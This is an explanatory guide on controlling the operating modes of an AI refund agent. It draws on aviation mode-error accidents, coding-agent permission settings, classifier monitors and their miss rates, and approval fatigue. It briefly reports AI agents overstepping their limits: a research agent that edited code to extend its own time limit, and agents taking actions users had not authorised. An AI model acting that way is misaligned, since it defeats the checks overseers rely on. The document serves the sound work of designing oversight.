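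People can also choose a powerful mode for good reason and then forget to leave it. The Triconex Tricon is a safety controller, a computer that shuts down industrial equipment when conditions become dangerous. Engineers turn a physical key to "PROGRAM" when they need to change its instructions. In 2017 attackers targeted one of these controllers with the HatMan malware. The US government advisory *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (ICS-CERT, 2018) explains that the malware could deploy its payload only with the key in the PROGRAM position. ICS-CERT doesn't report where the key was at the plant, so we can only infer that somebody had left it in PROGRAM.

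The advisory repeats the manufacturer's advice never to leave a controller in that mode, and to show an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in that position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that operators should remove and secure the key. All these measures rely on someone turning the key back. At the shop, any extra access engineers need for a repair should instead expire after an hour, and the clerks' screens should show an alarm until then.

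### Mode error

Mode error occurs when an operator does something that would be correct in one mode while the system is in another. For example, a clerk who believes the agent is in shadow mode might tell it to approve every claim, just to see what it would propose. Mode error can happen only when the operator has lost track of the mode and the same action has different effects in different modes.

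It probably contributed to the crash of Air Inter flight 148 on 20 January 1992, when an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The primary source is the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* gives a detailed account.

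The A320's pilots used a single knob to set the descent. A push-button determined whether the autopilot treated the number as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. Both appeared in the same window, 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The crew intended to descend at 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives puts the normal rate at about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground about 45 seconds after it began to descend.

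Investigators considered it highly probable that the crew had confused the two modes but couldn't prove it. The pilots also communicated badly and concentrated on the aircraft's sideways position, and Air Inter hadn't installed a system to warn them that the ground was near. The display labelled the active mode next to the number, so the crash is evidence that a correct label isn't enough to prevent confusion. Later displays show the same vertical speed as "-3300".

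In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, a chapter of the official report, the commission criticised mode indications shown in small letters and digits. Pilots had to look straight at them and decode them, and a crew that only glanced might misunderstand what the autopilot was doing. The commission also doubted that training would solve the problem, because a crew's cross-checking could be disrupted however well trained they were.

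Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, explain why more capable automation makes mode error harder to avoid. With a simple device such as a word processor, a user who has lost track of the mode does no harm until she acts. An automated system keeps acting on its own, so its supervisor can also make the mistake of not stepping in. In a simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots, 65 per cent didn't realise during an aborted take-off that the automation was controlling engine thrust. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Some pilots could describe the modes accurately afterwards but hadn't used that knowledge when they needed it. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to rely on a clerk's memory of a training course.

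### Mode changes that nobody ordered

An indirect mode switch is one that the system makes without an explicit command from its operator. Sarter and Woods describe a case that contributed to the crash of another A320, at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which normally changes only the target. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the selection also switched the autopilot to a mode that left the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

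In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues looked for such switches by comparing a model of the software with a model of what the pilot does and sees. In their partly invented example, an aircraft is descending automatically towards an altitude where a speed limit begins. If it is still too fast 750 feet above that altitude, the software levels it off, then resumes the descent once it has slowed to three knots below the limit. The pilot sees a speed message appear and disappear, but the mode display doesn't change. The researchers suggest announcing both when the descent stops and when it resumes, which they expect to make confusion less likely but not to rule it out.

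Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who co-wrote the paper, had earlier led work that identified six design features that can cause mode confusion. The refund shop could have all six.

| Design feature | How it could appear in the shop |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | A box labelled "limit" shows the limit per refund on one screen and the limit per day on another |
| Inconsistent behaviour | "Pause" cancels waiting refunds for late parcels but lets those for damaged goods go out |
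| Indirect mode switch | A server restarts overnight and loads its default mode, which is live |
| Lack of feedback | The agent drops to shadow mode at noon, and the clerks' screens look the same as before |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The software rejects a stop command while a batch of payments is running |
| Unintended side effect | Moving the agent to shadow mode also clears the list of claims waiting for a clerk |

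A power cut would cause an upward switch on the server in the third row, so every machine should start in stopped mode. The shop can also search its specification for such faults before anyone builds the screens. Byrnes and Sturton describe four kinds of design flaw, including indirect switches, and give a property for each that a specification should satisfy. For the refund agent, one such property could be that no sequence of events leads into live mode without a command backed by a valid grant. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader method of hazard analysis that also covers people and organisations.

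Berg's grant deliberately includes some indirect switches, such as the drop to shadow mode when no clerk is logged in. These switches are useful, but they can still mislead people. If the agent drops to shadow mode at noon and nobody notices, the rest of its 20 claims will go unanswered while the clerks assume the agent is handling them. The software should hand those claims to a clerk and sound an alert. It must also never return the agent to live mode automatically, for example as soon as a clerk logs in, the way the aircraft automatically resumes its descent.

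### Indicators and confirmations

An indicator should show what the agent can do now, not which mode somebody selected. In a special condition quoted by the FAA, European authorities ruled that the position of an autopilot's mode button is not an acceptable indication of the active mode. The shop should therefore repeat the test from step 6 every minute and display the result with its time. If the latest result is more than two minutes old, the screen should read "mode unknown", and the clerk should stop the agent.

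The screen should show the mode next to its limits and how much of each has been used, with units. During Knight's accident, senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits, so they had to remember them. A useful line on the clerks' screen would be "LIVE: 85 of 250 euros paid in the last 24 hours, 6 of 20 claims decided today".

Each mode should also be recognisable from across the room, for example by a coloured frame around the whole screen with the mode's name in large letters. Every mode needs its own sign, because people are slow to notice when something disappears. In Sarter and Woods' experiment, some pilots took several minutes to notice that the indication guiding their descent had disappeared, although they were looking at the display. If the shop marks live mode with a red frame and shadow mode with none, a clerk may not notice when the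 agent switches to shadow mode and stops paying.

A mode change should also make a sound, because clerks spend the day reading and may miss a visual signal. The shop should reserve that sound for mode changes and dangerous states, or staff will come to ignore it, as Knight's staff ignored their emails.

Only upward switches should require confirmation. Asking "Are you sure?" is a weak safeguard, because the operator clicks the same button whether the settings are right or wrong. A better check is to have her type the daily limit from the signed grant and have the software compare it with the limit in force in the payment system. If somebody has configured 2,500 euros instead of 250, the numbers won't match and the switch halts. The second technician should read the limit from her own screen, so that she doesn't just agree with a number she has heard.

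The shop shouldn't extend this confirmation to routine work. Sarter and Woods consider a design in which every team member, human or machine, must consent to each input, and object that it would defeat the purpose of automation meant to reduce people's work. An upward switch may happen once a month, which is rare enough for people to take the confirmation seriously.

Before going live, the shop can run a quick test of its indicators by showing each clerk the screen for two seconds and asking which mode the agent is in and what it may pay. If clerks answer incorrectly in a quiet room, they will also make mistakes on a busy afternoon, so the shop should change the screen before blaming them.

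## Noticing when live authority grows without a decision

The shop can authorise, test and record a mode switch because it is a single event. But an agent can also gain power while its official mode stays the same. For example, a clerk gets used to clicking "approve". A manager lets the agent handle lost parcels during a carrier's strike and forgets to end the exception. An engineer gives it a tool for issuing vouchers so that it can settle one complaint. The supplier replaces the language model. Each change may be sensible at the time, and the clerks' screens still show the mode that Anna Berg approved.

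The best evidence of how live authority grows without a decision comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Their suppliers describe the permission settings in detail, and Anthropic has published figures on how people use them.

### Permission settings in coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has six settings called permission modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, four of them range from planning to working without checks.

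| Setting | What the agent does without asking | Nearest mode in this reference |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reads files and runs exploratory commands, then proposes a plan | Advisory |
| Manual | Reads files | Approval |
| Auto | Everything, subject to checks in the background | Live, with a statistical checker |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Live, without a checker |

The other two are variants. One also lets the agent edit files without asking, and the other allows only tools that somebody approved in advance. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews risky actions instead of the developer. Most file reads, and most edits inside the project folder, skip this review.

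OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that its coding agent, Codex, has two separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can reach, and the approval policy determines when it has to ask for approval. A developer who turns off approval requests but keeps the sandbox gives Codex more autonomy without extending its reach. Having two settings also makes growth in authority easier to notice, because an auditor can check each one separately. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI lists the permitted sandbox modes in a central file and leaves out full access. Anthropic said in August that it was building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

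### Clicks and exceptions that last

In Claude Code, a developer can give the agent more authority while answering a routine approval request. When the agent asks to run a shell command, one possible answer is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A developer who turns off all checks has to accept a warning the first time, but according to Anthropic, the software saves the answer and skips the warning in later sessions. These shortcuts are reasonable for someone working alone on her own computer, but in the shop they would let a clerk make an upward switch without a grant.

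The plan setting can also permit more than its name suggests. If a developer starts a terminal session with the bypass setting available, Claude Code still instructs the model not to edit during planning but does not enforce the ban. Any edit the model attempts goes through without a permission prompt.

Some limits can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. If a developer tells Claude in conversation not to push code to the shared repository, the classifier will block attempts to push. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

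Exceptions to review tend to accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. These may be shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so between 24 and 48 per cent of users had given the agent almost unlimited permission. Such rules apply in the manual setting, whose name suggests that a person reviews every action. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, so it can be the stricter setting for these users.

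Annoyance is one reason people write rules that let an agent run commands without asking. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the writer often didn't understand what Claude Code was trying to do or why. The writer got annoyed at approving commands over and over and began to give blanket permission for many common ones.

### Changes by the supplier

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode instead of manual mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions do so on every plan. The software shows a notice, and users who had chosen their own default keep it. But a company whose policy was to use the standard settings now had agents in a more powerful mode without deciding to make that change.

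The starting mode could also depend on a seemingly unrelated setting. Before version 2.1.302, a scripted run could start in auto mode because the user had turned off telemetry, the reporting of usage data to Anthropic. A user who did this for privacy might have given the agent more freedom to act.

A supplier can also change a safeguard without changing its name. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an unattended run ended at that point because nobody was there to ask. According to the current documentation, an unattended agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. A team that relied on the run ending would have lost that protection through an update. The classifier has also changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the error rates Anthropic published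 for Sonnet 4.6 may no longer apply.

### What the usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was above 40 per cent. Over roughly the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to 9 per cent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

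Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work, but they do it by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

The data don't show whether this growing trust is justified. Experienced users may interrupt more because they have better judgement or, as Anthropic acknowledges, because they take on harder tasks. Not every interruption corrects a mistake, since 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, part of the rise may only reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences.

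There is also evidence that they are right to trust it more. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, which makes the result less certain. Software is also unusually easy to check because a developer can run it, whereas a clerk can't test a refusal that way before the customer receives it.

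Anthropic's August article adds that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in its earlier account, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with checks bypassed. Someone who reads every prompt will also approve 97 per cent of them if 97 per cent are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39 per cent of the agent's plans that users reject, but a developer may reject a harmless plan because she wants a different design. Testing whether people read the prompts requires showing them one that they should refuse.

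### Approval as oversight or as habit

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

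These testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so a developer protecting a live database would probably do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

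The best argument for approving each action is that a person knows what she wants and can recognise a harmful action that no rule forbids. Anthropic agrees that this is true of careful reviewers, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It opposes laws that would require approval of every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Fewer interruptions also benefit Anthropic's business, so independent research on this question is valuable.

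*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and reaches a similar view of approval prompts. Passi and Singh argue that intervention works only if people know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and can control it. Without these, a prompt may give only the appearance of supervision, and the user takes the blame for failures she couldn't have prevented. A more reliable agent can make this worse, because people relax when it is nearly always right. Rather than propose a classifier, Passi and Singh want builders to make the agent's work easier to inspect and employers to give reviewers the time, training and authority to act on what they find.

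A classifier doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes of its own.

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4 per cent |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17 per cent |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7 per cent |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an outside firm | Missed 12 per cent at first and 7 per cent after improvements |

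The second row is the most relevant to growing authority but the least precise, because it covers only 52 cases. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. The classifier also sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions.

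*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable feature at OpenAI, in which a separate agent decides, in place of the user, whether Codex may leave its sandbox. According to the paper, this reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its tools. Anthropic removes both from its classifier's input so that neither the agent nor a hostile web page can persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also reports that including them made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

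For most routine actions, a classifier with a narrow sandbox is better than a person who has stopped reading. The sandbox matters more because it also limits actions the classifier misses. People should keep the few decisions where an error would be serious, and the organization should measure whether they still catch such errors.

### Comparing the grant with reality

Every day, the shop should compare what the agent can do with what Berg's grant permits. An engineer might find the following on 16 November, two weeks into the trial.

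| | In the grant | In fact | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim types | Damaged goods and late parcels | Also lost parcels | An exception made during a strike |
| Limit per order | 200 euros | 200 euros | No change |
| Ways to compensate customers | Refunds | Refunds and vouchers | A tool added for one complaint |
| Order database | Read only | Read and write | A password left over from a repair |
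| Language model | The one tested with version 14 | A newer one | An update by the supplier |

The shop should compare the agent's current permissions with the signed grant, because a program that compares them with yesterday's would report each small change once and then treat it as normal. It should get the current permissions from the systems the agent could affect, such as the payment system and the database, which can each report which accounts have access and what those accounts may do. The agent's own configuration lists only the tools that somebody registered there. For the most important limits, the shop should also repeat the tests it ran before going live.

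Two permissions that are low-risk separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can only read customers' addresses or only send email poses a small risk, but one with both permissions can send the addresses to a stranger. Someone should therefore review all of an agent's permissions together whenever it gains a new one.

The agent must not be able to edit the limits or the records used in the comparison. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 case in which the software company Sakana AI limited how long its research agent could run an experiment. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster.

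Expiry dates catch some of what the comparison misses. Each exception needs its own date, earlier than the end of the grant, so that the exception for lost parcels ends with the strike. When Berg renews the grant, she should start from an empty list and add back only the permissions the agent used and somebody can justify. If she starts from the current list, every leftover permission will look like something she has already approved.

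### An approver with nine seconds

None of this would reveal that a clerk has stopped reading. Suppose the shop runs the agent in approval mode, and one clerk approves all 400 refund decisions. In the first week, this takes her the whole day. Three months later, it takes her an hour, or nine seconds per decision.

If she needs at least 45 seconds to read a request, look at the photo and check the order, she can properly review at most 80 cases in an hour. She can't have properly reviewed the other 320. If the agent proposes four wrong refunds a day and the cases she reviews are a random selection, she will see fewer than one of the four on average.

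But nine seconds is only an average. She might clear 390 obvious cases in three seconds each and spend four minutes on each of the other ten, which could be a good use of her time. The shop should therefore look at the spread of approval times as well as the average. Even then, a long time may only mean that she left a case open while she took a break.

A drop in her refusals is just as ambiguous. If she refused eight proposals a day in the first week and now refuses one, she may have become careless or the agent may have improved. The shop can find out which by planting two proposals a day that she should refuse, such as a refund for a parcel the customer never sent back. Staff should know that some proposals are tests but not which ones. The payment system must reject the planted refunds even if she approves them.

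If ten cases are planted each week, a clerk who catches 80 per cent of them in the long run will catch five or fewer in only about 3 per cent of weeks, so a week that bad is a strong sign that something has changed. Her speed probably comes from skill if she catches nine, but if she catches only two, the agent is in practice running in live mode without authorisation.

Telling her to slow down is unlikely to help for long. The shop could instead send her only the 40 proposals in which a mistake would do the most harm, giving her 90 seconds for each in the same hour. Berg then has to decide how much power the agent has over the other 360. If the evidence is good enough, she can sign a grant for live mode with its own limits. Otherwise, clerks should decide those cases themselves.

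### Lowering the mode automatically

The shop should choose the triggers for lowering the mode in advance, when nobody has a backlog to clear. Berg's grant already includes several, such as a reported serious error or an update by the supplier, but the shop needs a few more to cover gradual growth in live authority.

| Trigger | New mode |
|---|---|
| The agent can do something that the grant doesn't permit | Stopped |
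| The clerk catches five or fewer of the week's ten planted proposals | Shadow |
| The checker refuses three proposals in a row | Shadow |

The first trigger stops the agent completely because moving it to shadow mode would leave the extra permission in place. The last one copies Claude Code's limit of three blocked actions in a row. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and each error is independent, the chance of it wrongly blocking three given ordinary actions in a row is about 1 in 16 million. In practice the errors are related, because an agent that doesn't know why it was refused may try nearly the same thing again. Three blocks in a row therefore usually mean a lasting problem with either the agent or the classifier.

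Claude Code then falls back to manual approval, and auto mode resumes once the developer approves the action in question. This step is less suitable for the shop. Someone who approves 97 per cent of prompts will probably approve this one too, although a rare prompt after a series of blocks may get more attention than usual. The shop should fall back to shadow mode instead, because approval mode is a poor fallback when the problem may be that people approve everything.

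People can also get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training exercises as false positives, so those exercises stayed in use too long. The refund agent should therefore drop to a lower mode as soon as a trigger fires, before anyone judges whether the alarm was justified. If a trigger keeps firing for no good reason, the shop should change it by a recorded decision.

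### Finding the runs that used a faulty configuration

When the shop discovers a fault, it needs to know which decisions the fault affected. Suppose somebody finds on the morning of 20 November that one of the agent's two machines has been misreading delivery dates since the morning of 12 November. The agent decides 20 claims a day, split evenly between the machines, and checking a decision takes five minutes.

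| What the shop recorded | Decisions to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration and the machine for each decision | 80 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| The dates of configuration changes, but not the machine | 160 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Neither | All 360 since 2 November | 30 hours |

Besides what the shadow log contained, the record of each live decision should identify the machine, the mode, the grant, the version of the checker, the permissions and limits in force, and the person who approved the decision, if anyone did. It should contain the values that actually applied, which may differ from those in the configuration file. If the record just copies from the file that the agent had read access to the database, it will miss the cases where the agent had more access than that.

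Customers of outside testing firms have this problem too, but they can't inspect the systems involved. A 2026 commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes solving it by contract. After the incidents of that summer, the testing firm Irregular said its customers' public disclosures traced to the same issue in one test scenario. A customer whose contract covers only its own tests might never hear about a fault found in someone else's test.

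The commentary proposes three contract terms. The tester would keep a dated record of each run, including the test environment's version, the actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, and where the evidence is kept. It would have to notify a customer of any serious fault in systems the customer's runs had used, whoever found the fault. The customer could also demand that the tester check past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. Passi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations using agents require access to incident records, with independent review.

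The proposal is one commentator's opinion and has weak points. The tester would decide what counts as a serious fault, and a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get the terms. Keeping detailed records for long enough also costs money. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a test run that had gone wrong in January, so a tester that deleted its records after six months could not have identified the affected customers.

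The refund shop could ask its own supplier for the same terms. The supplier should record which model version answered each request, give notice before changing the version, and be able to list the shop's decisions that used a version later found to be faulty. If the supplier can't provide this, the shop can still save the reported version number with each decision, but it would have to trust that the number is correct.
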